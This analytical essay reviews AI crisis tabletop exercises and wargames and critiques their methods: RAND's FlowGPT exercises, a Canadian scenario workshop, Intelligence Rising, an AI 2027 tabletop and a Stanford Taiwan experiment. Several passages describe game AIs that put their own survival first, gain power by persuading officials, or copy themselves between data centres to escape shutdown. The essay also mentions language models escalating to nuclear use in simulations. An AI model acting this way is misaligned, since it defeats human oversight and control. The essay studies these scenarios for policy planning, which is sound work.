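The ministers had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks independently and had to rely on what its developer volunteered, which might well play the risks down. The officials therefore wanted governments to have their own technical capacity to evaluate models and to receive structured information from developers. RAND adds that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to obtain more of this information.

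A ministry's leverage over a developer it funds works best before anything has gone wrong. The ministry can require, as a condition of the grant, that the developer report serious misuse within a day and let government specialists test each new version. Once the attacks have begun, the ministry's main threat is to stop the funding, which would hurt its own investment.

The two requests also suit different turns. Information from the developer would help with FlowGPT, but the state has no contract with the company behind the open rival. Testing is useful in both turns, but access is easier in the second because government specialists can download the open model. They could at least tell ministers whether it is as capable as FlowGPT, which would affect whether restricting FlowGPT still made sense.

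One of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, does the kind of testing that the players wanted, so the result is convenient for it. But RAND's American games on jobs and taxes led to a similar recommendation, and others have noticed that Europe lacks a trusted testing body. CEPA's commentary *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* compares Europe with Britain (Mythos is a model made by the American company Anthropic). The British institute has secure testing processes and a 2024 agreement with the United States on shared methods and staff exchanges. In CEPA's view, Europe has legal authority over AI but no body that companies and security agencies would trust with their most sensitive models.

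Wilkinson and colleagues want to give institutes of this kind formal roles in a crisis, with the money and political standing to perform them. Ministers would then know whom to ask, but the institutes could become less useful. Much of their access comes from agreements with AI companies, and a company may share less with an institute whose findings could lead to a shutdown. A government could reduce this problem by making disclosure compulsory, or by letting the institute advise while somebody else gives the orders.

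### Defences and warnings

National agencies in the exercise had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Players suggested measures ranging from restricting access to FlowGPT to simulating attacks on critical systems. To prepare, they wanted systematic reviews of cyber defences. Such reviews are useful in both turns of the exercise, and a government can order one without offending its national AI company.

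The players preferred giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk over issuing broad public warnings or staying silent. For example, the government might tell hospitals which software to update that night and whom to call if they can't. This approach is more concrete than anything the players in Robot Insurgency proposed, though no hospital managers or members of the public were there to react to it.

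The EU's Cyber Blueprint of 2025 sets out who does what in a cyber crisis. On 10 and 11 June 2026, about 5,000 experts took part in Cyber Europe, an exercise that the EU's cybersecurity agency organised around an attack on rail and shipping networks. The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU’s first cyber defence test* (2026) describes the exercise as the first EU-wide test of the Blueprint. It also tested the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, which helps respond to incidents.

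Much of the damage in the FlowGPT scenario would presumably fall under that plan, because a hospital locked out of its records needs the same help whichever tool the attacker used. A cyber plan probably doesn't cover who can restrict a commercial AI model or who judges how dangerous its open rival is. European governments may therefore need to add only a fairly short AI annex to their existing plans, with a threshold, a testing body and a contract with each developer they fund.

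### Agreements that are ready before the crisis

The officials also disagreed about whether a government should share its threat intelligence only within a small trusted group or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Some form of cooperation was clearly necessary, since both the attacks and the models cross borders. Sharing within a small group is safer and faster, while sharing widely reaches more of the victims but may show the attackers what investigators know. Negotiations during the crisis were too slow, so the officials wanted international frameworks they could activate quickly.

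This is the main concern of the Chatham House paper. Wilkinson and colleagues think that competition between the United States and China makes a binding global agreement on AI close to impossible at present, but that a crisis may change this. They recommend drafting agreements now so that they are ready if it does. Their model is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American-led drafters had a text on a group of refrigerant gases ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, and agreement came relatively quickly once the politics changed in 2016.

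A draft of this kind needs a fixed core, including the main obligations and the wording. It also needs parts that governments can swap to suit the emergency, and enforcement bodies that already exist. Alongside it, the paper proposes:

- emergency lines between decision-makers, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow
- teams of technical experts from allied countries who can respond to an incident together
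- trusted channels through which companies can warn governments
- joint investigations, so that several countries can say publicly who or what was responsible
- shutdown mechanisms built into AI systems

The last item would help with FlowGPT but not with downloaded copies of its open rival.

Drafting an agreement in advance is harder than the ozone example suggests. Wilkinson and colleagues say that governments can leave the most contentious questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until the agreement comes into force, but also that they must agree at the first-draft stage on the key obligations and, in general terms, on how to manage enforcement. Those are much the same questions that have blocked a treaty so far. Modest protocols for sharing warnings seem more realistic to prepare in advance than a treaty that limits what states may build.

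The players in the FlowGPT exercises also saw the crisis as an opportunity, because it brought attention, money and political will for lasting improvements. Wilkinson and colleagues studied when crises lead to such improvements by comparing the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the Covid-19 pandemic. Unlike Chorev and Predd, who chose crises that had changed policy, they included a case they count as a failure. In their account, the financial crisis produced lasting rules because it harmed all the major powers, capable institutions already existed, the facts were reasonably clear and a few bodies had real authority. WannaCry was limited enough for technical experts to coordinate informally. The pandemic was far larger, but governments argued about its origin and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything.

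Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they can be compared with the exercise. In FlowGPT, the facts are disputed, no trusted body can evaluate the model, and other countries can blame the government that paid for it. By Chatham House's criteria, this looks like a poor candidate for a global agreement. Cooperation between technical experts, as with WannaCry, seems more likely.

### A day in Ottawa

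On 26 March 2025, more than a year before RAND published the European findings, Canadian officials discussed cross-border AI emergencies at a full-day workshop in Ottawa. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The approximately 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Unlike RAND's players, they received a background paper beforehand.

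The participants didn't respond to an unfolding incident. They split into groups, and each group discussed a possible world in 2030, what would be dangerous about it and what governments should do. As Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain, the organisers started from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the front. These gave 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

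1. AI stops improving much, but its use spreads.
2. AI is close to human level and might suddenly go further.
3. Several companies or countries have superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in most or all mental tasks) and can control it.
4. One company or country has it and can control it.
5. Superintelligence exists and nobody can control it.

The first group thought that the spread of AI would transform national security even without technical progress. The group that discussed a single superintelligence under American control was much more alarmed. Several participants named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, and one suggested that a rival might attack before the gap grew too large. The group also observed that the belief that somebody had superintelligence could destabilise the world even if it was false. Independent testing might therefore prevent a war by credibly showing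 that such a claim is false.

This group's recommendations include emergency plans, archives that don't depend on digital systems, and diplomatic and economic sanctions on whoever controls the superintelligence. The sanctions are a remarkable proposal from a workshop that the Canadian government co-hosted, because the scenario put the superintelligence under American control and the group expected the head of one company to have ultimate control of it. Participants also imagined the controlling country pretending to destroy the system and secretly carrying on. An agreement prepared in advance would do little to prevent that unless it provided for some means of inspection.

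Across the groups, participants wanted international monitoring of AI capabilities, with concrete metrics and "response triggers". This supports the European finding more independently than another RAND game would, although the trigger in Ottawa would be a model becoming able to do something dangerous, while in the FlowGPT debate it would be attacks reaching a certain scale. A good plan would probably have both, since a capability trigger gives more warning and an attack trigger is harder to dispute.

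The workshop's main conclusion is less convincing as a result. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. A good argument for this is that even a small chance of something so consequential deserves a plan. But three of the five scenarios assumed superintelligence by 2030, and the organisers had favoured extreme cases because governments neglect them. As in RAND's 1995 exercises, that choice made an alarming conclusion likely. The executive summary also combines the discussion with background literature and doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views.

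These qualifications are easily lost. The Network for Strategic Analysis's later paper *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* reports that the exercise walked officials through the risks and "concluded governments must prepare now" for such systems. A reader could easily think the officials reached this conclusion themselves.

The organisers propose that governments respond to an uncontrolled superintelligence by isolating or destroying the data centre where it runs and, if it escaped, shutting down the internet and large parts of the world's digital infrastructure. Governments would also have stockpiles, paper-based backup systems and "citizen defence brigades". Nobody in Ottawa had to carry out these measures, even in a game, so the workshop offers no evidence on whether officials would order them in time. A tabletop exercise could test one of them, such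 as the internet shutdown, by having players work out who would sign the order and how they would tell anyone afterwards.

### Geneva, July 2026

Chatham House and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, held a tabletop exercise in Geneva on 7 July 2026. Neither organisation appears to have published results, so it is not yet clear whether the exercise supports the findings from Ottawa and Europe.

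In an earlier funding proposal for the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, AI Safety Asia, one of the hosts, argued that deepfake fraud, AI-accelerated cyberattacks and infrastructure failures cross borders quickly, while governments have few or no mechanisms for coordinating a response. This was its case for funding rather than a finding from an exercise. It planned a 55-minute session with ministers, private follow-up calls and a short memo for those who attended. It would count the project a success if governments or institutions were helping to design three or four concrete proposals afterwards, at least one of them with a senior decision-maker's support. This standard is stricter than that of most exercises, because participants' enthusiasm would not be enough to meet it.

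Geneva was a sensible place for such an exercise. That summer, the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance there and invited all 193 member states (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Wilkinson and colleagues had already suggested the Dialogue as a place for governments to discuss draft agreements informally.

An exercise with several governments could also fill a gap in the FlowGPT sessions. RAND Europe and its partners ran them in one country at a time, so German officials could only guess what France would do, and nobody found out what happens when one government declares a crisis but a neighbour that funds the company responsible does not. If the hosts in Geneva tried something similar, the most useful thing they could publish is how long the first government waited before telling the others, and what it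 left out.

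## Open-ended games about the race to build advanced AI

In some games, teams play rival governments and AI companies, and the later turns are unscripted, unlike those in RAND's scripted two-turn exercises. What happens depends on what the teams do to each other and on a facilitator, who decides what each action achieves.

Intelligence Rising is the best documented of these games. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began it as an unstructured role-play in 2017 and gave it written rules in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

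### One round of Intelligence Rising

Four teams usually play the United States, China, an American technology company such as Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Each team has a budget, a number of AI researchers, and scores for military strength ("hard power"), influence ("soft power") and hacking ability ("cyber power"). The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, and the study describe a round roughly like this:

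1. Each team works out a strategy in private and negotiates with the others.
2. It chooses two actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or recruiting researchers. At least one has to be public.
3. It assigns its researchers to new technologies on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances unlock which others.
4. All the teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen.
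5. The facilitator decides what each action achieves with the help of six-sided dice, on which a 5 or a 6 is a success.
6. The facilitator narrates the results and adjusts the scores, including a shared score for global stability.

China's team might secretly spend cyber power to steal Alphabet's research. If the dice roll succeeds, the facilitator tells only China's players, and Alphabet may not find out until several rounds later that it has lost its lead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this kind of theft was one of the most common events across all their games and often surprised the victims near the end.

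A round takes about half an hour and covers two years. A full game has four to six rounds and lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. A team wins if one of its powers or its budget stays three points ahead of everyone else's for a full turn, or if it safely builds AGI or a comparably powerful set of AI services. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if somebody builds such a system without enough safety work. In most endings, a final dice roll decides whether the system is safe.

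### What three facilitators remember

The evidence from the 43 games is limited. The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but they have forms for only 17. For the study, Alexander Saeri, an author who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how the facilitator's own views had changed. The three then met and grouped their answers.

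Having them write separately first was sensible, but they had been comparing notes for years. They had also designed the game and are authors of the paper. The study mostly describes frequency with phrases such as "in most games" and "in quite a few games", so readers can't tell whether a pattern appeared 15 times or 35.

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38. Of these, university courses, other training courses and student groups arranged 19, think tanks and NGOs seven, and AI companies four. The list has no category for government, though three games fall under "other". At least 39 of the 43 games included some people who worked on AI or were training to. These players probably knew more about AI than many of the officials in RAND's exercises, but less about how a cabinet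 works.

The patterns they produced are easy to believe, partly because the rules encourage many of them:

| What recurred | What the rules contribute |
|---|---|
| Companies race, and a team that is behind often attacks the leader near the end | Safely building the final technology wins the game, so the others have a reason to stop it |
| Governments react too late | The designers made companies run ahead unless governments act early |
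| China nationalises its AI companies more easily than the United States does | An American attempt has to pass an extra check, for example for opposition in Congress |
| Somebody breaks the treaty, in the few games that have one | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply |
| Global stability falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | New AI products create "concerns" that lower it unless players deal with them |

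The designers made governments slow in these rules because regulators had been slow with cars and social media. Since they built slow government into the game, it can't count as a finding from the 43 games.

The rules explain less of the players' other behaviour. Those playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. American companies also made deals with their government but acted without its knowledge much more often. Since most players were European or American, this difference may mainly reflect what Westerners expect of China, as may the finding that China usually took AI safety at least as seriously as the United States did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that players who portray a country confidently also portray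 it accurately.

No team ever delayed deploying its final system because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players worried about AI risk outside the game. A player who waits at the end of a long afternoon doesn't win, an incentive to deploy that comes from the game, though the same choice by real executives would be alarming. In one online game, a member of the American team helped Alphabet gamble on an AGI that might have destroyed everyone. He later wrote that he was unnerved by how easily he gave up on cooperation. During play he had realised that almost any winner was better than everybody losing, but he thought he shouldn't act on this, to keep the game fun and competitive.

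Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They note that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic background, that players tended to be young, educated and well off, and that start-ups appear only as outside shocks, although they built many of the leading models. They would like other teams to develop such games so that people can compare the lessons. RAND has since built one about relations between states as AGI arrives, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025).

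In 2019, the game's designers made AI advance faster in the game than in their own median estimates, to persuade players that progress might surprise them. Real progress was then closer to the game's pace than to those estimates.

### Two starting points and two endings

The AI Futures Project, a US non-profit, runs a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superhuman. More than 200 people have taken part, including experts and policymakers, according to a listing by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals.

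*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, announces a session whose scenario begins in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Players take the roles of the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months, so the game follows events much more closely than Intelligence Rising does. The description lists no victory conditions, and players try to do what their character would realistically do.

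Some things are outside the players' control. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people in which its author, the AI researcher Steven Adler, played the AI. AI progress followed the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and Adler rolled dice at the start to determine what his character valued. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity. The human players could respond to that AI, but they could make progress slower than the forecast only through their characters' actions.

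Another participant has described two sessions that started differently. In one, the US administration was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the participant expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent country, and it also considered American dominance unacceptable. The AI companies, Europe and the other actors behaved as the players thought they would in reality, and the AIs won easily.

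The participant attributes this to bargaining power. Without a deal, the United States will probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore gains from almost any deal that gives it a share of the future, so an American president who wants a pause can get one. A Chinese leader who wants the same pause has less computing power and less influence abroad. In the game, China couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. China also had nothing to offer the American government and the leading company, which weren't worried about a takeover.

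This is a good argument, but someone could have made it from the starting positions without running the game. The designers settled much of the ending when they decided which country was frightened and which had the computers. The session also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build a coalition, and one of the organisers thought China could have played more aggressively. If the session had started two years earlier, the same players might have got their treaty.

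Two sessions are too few to separate these causes. The AI's goals also come from a random draw, so the humans may have faced a more dangerous opponent in the second game. The AIs gained power largely by persuading people, until everyone important had an AI adviser. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. If the facilitator had ruled that a suspicious president ignores such advice, the AIs might have needed another way to gain power.

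The easy human victory also began from something close to the organisers' preferred policy. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The game is poor evidence that the plan would work, because the players started with a government that wanted it, and getting such a government is the hardest part. *AI 2027* is also somewhat circular. Its creators say that wargames informed the scenario, so players who find the exercise convincing are partly agreeing with earlier players.

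### The facilitator's beliefs

In the AI Futures exercise, the facilitator is called "Reality" and plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. If the US team orders a data centre to shut down while an AI is copying itself elsewhere, the facilitator decides whether the order came in time, based on their own guess about how fast the AI spreads.

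Dice only partly solve this, because somebody has to decide when to roll and set the odds. An action in Intelligence Rising that needs one success works a third of the time with one die and about 70 percent of the time with three (1 − (2/3)³). A facilitator who raises a team from one die to three for a clever plan therefore roughly doubles the plan's chance of success.

Smaller remarks from a facilitator can matter as much. In the online game with the gamble on AGI, China's player had thought only of anonymous cyberattacks against Alphabet. By the player's account, the facilitator then mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters in California, and the American president responded with nuclear weapons. The facilitator may have been right about international opinion, and players' memories of a hectic game can be wrong.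 But the remark apparently helped cause the war, which makes the game weaker evidence that AI races lead to war.

*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes a similar problem in The Endgame, a game for about 40 players. Teams were limited mainly by the game master's discretion, so players couldn't tell in advance whether they could, for example, build new chip factories in the desert as a single action.

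The obvious reply is that facilitators can write their rules down and vary them. The author of that post proposes limiting actions with explicit resources such as talent, capital and computing power, and adjusting the starting conditions between games. Intelligence Rising has already moved in this direction. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* explains that setting out the teams' powers and the way actions are resolved made sessions more consistent and meant that facilitators needed less expertise. (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Cambridge institute that helped develop the game.)

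A written rule can still be wrong. "Shutting down the data centre works on a 5 or 6" is a guess, but a critic can see it, object to it and rerun the game with the shutdown working on a 3 or higher. If the humans lose either way, the shutdown mattered less than it seemed to. Organisers could also have two facilitators rule separately on the same actions and publish how often they disagree. This would take little effort and would show how much a result depends on the facilitator, even without a controlled experiment.

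Strict rules also have drawbacks. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, warns that rigid teaching games can drift from reality and students may learn the rules instead of the subject. A few of the college's seminars have tried a simpler exercise in which language models speed up the rulings.

Using an AI model as the judge lets organisers repeat a game many times, but the rulings depend partly on the model. In *AGI Multi Agent Alignment Simulation*, a small project, AI models play the race and another model judges it. Older judge models made arithmetic mistakes when enforcing resource limits and gave fewer reasons for their decisions. Newer ones got the arithmetic right but still differed in how fully they explained their decisions. If an organiser always uses the same model, the game's outcomes may reflect that model's biases, just as they may reflect a human judge's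 beliefs.

### What a response plan can take from these games

Open-ended games help planners work out how an emergency might start and which relationships would fail first. The relationship between American AI companies and their government looks especially weak. CISA's playbook and the joint practices of October 2026 both depend on companies volunteering bad news, but players representing American companies in Intelligence Rising often concealed it. The game's incentives exaggerate this tendency, but planners should at least ask how officials would learn of an incident that a company wanted to hide.

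Agreements made in a hurry are another weak point. In the game that ended in nuclear war, the American team had drafted a treaty that included a Chinese promise not to hack anyone. China's player left that line out when posting an amended version. The American negotiator, who had to sign before the round ended, didn't notice the omission and signed. China then kept building up its cyber power without breaking the treaty. This is a small piece of evidence for Chatham House's proposal to draft agreements before a crisis, and for having a second person read them.

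The games also omit many of the people who would carry out a response. In early versions of Intelligence Rising, teams without advanced AI research or the power to regulate it had few actions available and rarely changed the outcome, so the designers concentrated on the teams that did. Players of the European Union in The Endgame apparently also found little to do. This may fairly reflect who controls the race, but a European health ministry with no influence over it would still have to deal with the damage and keep its hospitals running.

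The biggest obstacle to testing a procedure in these games is how much time each turn covers. Hugging Face and OpenAI went from the first public report of their incident to an explanation in five days. Even the shortest turn in the AI Futures exercise covers a month, and a round of Intelligence Rising covers two years. Players therefore combine verifying the report, finding the right official, isolating the system and checking that it is safe to restart into a single action such as "we contain it". The facilitator rules only on whether that action worked, so nobody learns which step would have failed.

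*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduces Snow Globe, software that lets AI models, people or a mixture of both play games in which any move is possible. One of its first demonstrations was a simulated tabletop exercise on responding to an AI incident. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes how the software can invent new injects in response to what players do. An exercise could therefore give a team a real response plan and keep changing the incident as the team follows it. However, a simulated official following the plan perfectly would be little evidence that a tired human official could do the same.

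Groups can also use a race game to test their own plans. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal protection movement met in Warsaw to test how their existing strategy would fare as AGI arrived. *AGI Animals Wargame* reports that moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts, and that mass mobilisation struggled under political crackdowns. None of the published accounts of Intelligence Rising or the AI Futures exercise describes a government team testing its emergency plan this way.

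## A crisis game run as an experiment with security experts

Unlike the organisers of the exercises described so far, researchers at Stanford University randomly varied a few details of one crisis across 48 teams to see which details affected the teams' decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the game, in which an AI-enabled weapon on an American warship misfires near Taiwan and kills members of the Chinese maritime militia (fishing boats and other small vessels that act for the Chinese state). The 214 players had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds.

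The archive of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, holds what appears to be the same game under the title *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas). According to the archive, sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024 and also included people from industry.

### Two moves and a form

The scenario is set in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles and up to 1,000 military trainers, China has rehearsed an invasion, and an American aircraft carrier group has arrived in the area. Militia boats crowd a destroyer that is having trouble steering, then fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing it extra security staff. Nobody is reported hurt, and the American commander doesn't shoot back.

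The players act as deputies to the President's senior security advisers, joined by the military commander for the region. They have to decide what to do about a new AI system that links all the ships' defensive weapons, selects targets and can fire without human approval. According to the briefing, letting the system run by itself makes the ships 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat. The President's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

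For the first move, each team describes the outcome it wants and ticks as many of these orders as it likes:

1. fire at Chinese vessels close to the carrier group
2. hold fire unless fired upon
3. hold fire without the President's approval
4. let the AI choose targets and fire
5. let the AI choose targets while a human decides whether to fire
6. leave both decisions to humans
7. hold fire at all costs

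In the second move, every team learns that the President let the weapon fire automatically, regardless of what the team had recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer has opened fire on militia boats and caused heavy casualties. People on Chinese social media are demanding punishment, and America's allies are waiting to see how it responds. Each team writes a response plan, describes the outcome it wants and ticks actions from a second list, which includes deterrence, attack, defence, calling up reserves, diplomacy, sanctions, economic incentives, intelligence gathering and cyber operations.

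The tick boxes don't include switching the weapon off, finding out why it fired or compensating the families. A team could write these steps into its plan, but the boxes are for handling the misfire as a military and diplomatic crisis with China. Most AI incident plans call for containment early, but the game is a poor guide to whether officials would remember to contain a faulty system.

### What the researchers changed

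Lamparth and colleagues varied three details, each with two versions.

| Detail | One version | The other version | Effect on the human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon accuracy (move 1) | Assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests | 95 to 99 percent | None detected |
| Crew training (move 1) | Computer-based training for everyone, hands-on training for some | Thorough training in conditions much like the crisis | None detected |
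| China's reaction (move 2) | Claims control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan; US intelligence reports that Xi Jinping thinks the time is right to take the island | Condemns the attack and announces exercises, but calls for calm; the militia boats withdraw | Detected |

The researchers randomly assigned each team a combination of accuracy and training for the first move, then a Chinese reaction for the second. That makes eight combinations, with an average of six teams in each. If the split was even, 24 teams saw each version of any one detail. Random assignment matters because teams differ before the game starts. If an organiser had given the accurate weapon to retired admirals and the unreliable one to academics, no one could tell whether a difference in their decisions came from the weapon or from their backgrounds.

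The President ignores any team that recommends holding fire, so every team faces the aftermath of the misfire and the second comparison includes cautious teams as well as bolder ones. If the weapon had misfired only for the teams that approved it, the researchers would have learned nothing about how cautious teams respond.

### What moved the teams

China's reaction changed what the human teams recommended, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. Lamparth and colleagues report the human teams' results only as "effect" or "no effect", so it's unclear whether a hostile China pushed a few more teams or most of them towards a tougher response. The researchers have posted their data and code, except for private information about the players, so somebody could probably calculate the effect sizes.

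The result on accuracy is surprising, because a weapon that misjudges up to three threats in ten seems much more dangerous than one that misjudges at most one in 20. Perhaps the teams distrusted any test result for a weapon that nobody had used in a crisis, or had already made up their minds about letting a machine fire. Accuracy may also have had an effect that a sample of 48 teams was too small to detect.

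The three changes also weren't equally strong, so the results don't establish that security experts care more about their opponent than about their equipment. The two versions of China's reaction describe very different crises, while the two versions of crew training differ by a few lines on a slide. China's reaction also combines several changes, including a secret speech, a claim to Taiwan's airspace and the position of the militia boats. The experiment shows that these changes mattered together but can't show which of them did.

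The human results reported with numbers concern how consistently teams acted across the two moves. Teams that chose aggressive orders in the first move had a 94 percent chance of acting aggressively in the second (95 percent confidence interval, 86 to 100 percent), compared with 65 percent (50 to 78 percent) for teams that began with de-escalatory orders. The gap of 29 percentage points is large, but the researchers didn't cause it by assigning teams to be aggressive. Teams that were already hawkish would probably act aggressively in both moves.

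The researchers also defined "aggressive" broadly. They put 12 of the 14 second-move options in that category, including deterrence and gathering foreign intelligence, and counted only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory. The 65 percent figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most of the cautious teams turned warlike. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

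They also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, language models from 2023 and 2024, simulate teams in the same game. The models behaved like the humans overall but favoured different actions. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models playing a nuclear crisis used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games.

### How many teams are enough?

The game had 214 players in 48 teams. Each team discussed its decision and handed in one form, so for most purposes the sample size is 48.

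Suppose that *n* teams see each version of a detail, and that a fraction *p* of teams would tick a particular box. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference between the two groups is then roughly

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 24 teams in each group and half of them ticking a given box, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 28 percentage points. Even if both groups had ticked "let the AI choose targets and fire" equally often, the true difference could be as large as 28 points in either direction. Where the experiment found "no effect", the researchers would probably have noticed a huge effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

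An earlier version of the results shows how much the numbers can move. Lamparth and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2024, when they had 107 players in 21 teams. At that stage they saw a tendency for the weapon's accuracy to affect decisions, though it was too weak to be statistically secure. With 48 teams, the tendency was gone. The figures on consistency became firmer:

| | 21 teams | 48 teams |
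|---|---|---|
| Aggressive in move 2 after aggressive orders in move 1 | 91% (76 to 100) | 94% (86 to 100) |
| Aggressive in move 2 after de-escalatory orders in move 1 | 67% (48 to 86) | 65% (50 to 78) |

The estimates barely changed as the number of teams grew from 21 to 48, but their intervals no longer overlap. With only 21 teams, the pattern of consistency could have been noise, and the results included a hint about accuracy that didn't last.

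The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of teams, so halving it takes four times as many teams. To get the margin for one tick box down to 10 points, the researchers would have needed about 190 teams on each side, or some 1,700 players in total, and very few organisers could find that many security experts.

An easier improvement is to vary three details in the same game, as this one did, so that every team counts towards all three comparisons. Organisers can also choose one or two outcomes in advance, because checking all 21 boxes at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce about one apparent effect by chance even when the detail makes no difference. They can also record measurements, such as the number of minutes before a team contacts Beijing, which usually contain more information than a tick.

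### What a comparison group adds

When only one group plays an exercise, the organisers can't tell whether a decision came from the plan, the people or the scenario. If a group of officials receives a new AI incident playbook and isolates the right data centre 20 minutes in, the playbook may be the reason. But the group may have included somebody who used to run a data centre, or the second inject may have made the answer obvious.

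A comparison group gets the same scenario and injects but no playbook. Ideally it gets a background paper of the same length instead, so that both groups spend equal time reading. If the organisers assign enough teams at random, the former data centre managers will be spread fairly evenly between the groups, and both groups will benefit equally from the helpful inject. Any remaining difference between the groups is then probably due to the playbook. RAND repeated its exercises many times but had no such comparison group.

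In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a report by NSI, a national security institute at George Mason University, two committees handled the same fictional crisis over a disabled American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. Human participants made up one committee, and GPT-4 played every member of the other. With only one committee of each kind, readers can't tell whether a difference between them reflects a difference between people and GPT-4 or a peculiarity of those particular people. A second human committee would at least have shown how much two groups of humans disagree in the same crisis.

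A comparison also helps with players' desire to do something, a bias that affects nearly every exercise. Teams in a game may escalate more readily than real officials would, but if the bias is about the same in both groups, the difference between them can still be informative. This fails when the bias is very strong, because if 94 percent of teams would act aggressively anyway, a more hostile opponent can hardly raise the figure.

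A comparison group also doesn't make the scenario more representative. A playbook that helps with a misfiring weapon near Taiwan may still be useless when an AI system is copying itself between data centres.

### The wargamer's trilemma

Comparison groups are useful, but few organisers use them, partly because of the cost. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) describe a deeper problem that they call the wargamer's trilemma. Designers want a game to be analytically useful, realistic and engaging, but each goal makes the others harder to achieve.

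Realistic details make a game harder to analyze because each one is another possible explanation for what players do. But if designers remove too many, players lose the reasons they would have had in real life. Realism can also make a game dull, since a player acting as a general will soon lose interest if they must choose rations and uniforms for thousands of troops. Engaging games tend to offer many possible actions, so researchers must run more games to see a pattern. A very simple game needs fewer runs, but bored players may answer carelessly.

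The International Crisis War Game is the clearest example of a game that gave up realism to make its results comparable across teams. Its designers wanted to know whether cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Teams of experts in nuclear and cyber policy play a national security cabinet for three hours. The designers vary parts of the scenario from team to team and record what each team does with its nuclear weapons.

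The countries and the map are invented because players tend to caricature real countries. The opponent follows a script, and nothing a team does in the first round changes the second, so a team that offers a generous concession gets the same reply as one that threatens war. The designers accepted this limitation so they could compare the teams' answers, as in RAND's nuclear exercises of the 1990s. Reddie and colleagues judge that the game maximises its usefulness for analysis.

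Invented countries are only a partial solution. Some of the same researchers built SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation, and found that players treated the large country at the top of the board as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although nothing on the board identified them that way.

The Taiwan game has the same kind of script but uses real countries and named American ships. Its players need less explanation and may find the crisis more believable. But they also bring their own opinions about China, which may outweigh anything in the briefing. Random assignment spreads those opinions across the groups without removing them.

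Island Intercept, another game that Reddie and colleagues discuss, has nearly the opposite design. Players representing the United States and China use cyber capabilities against each other, an umpire rolls dice to decide what happens, and one side can win. This is more engaging, but players face somewhat different decisions in each game, so it is harder to tell what caused a result. The designers partly compensate by running a survey experiment after the game.

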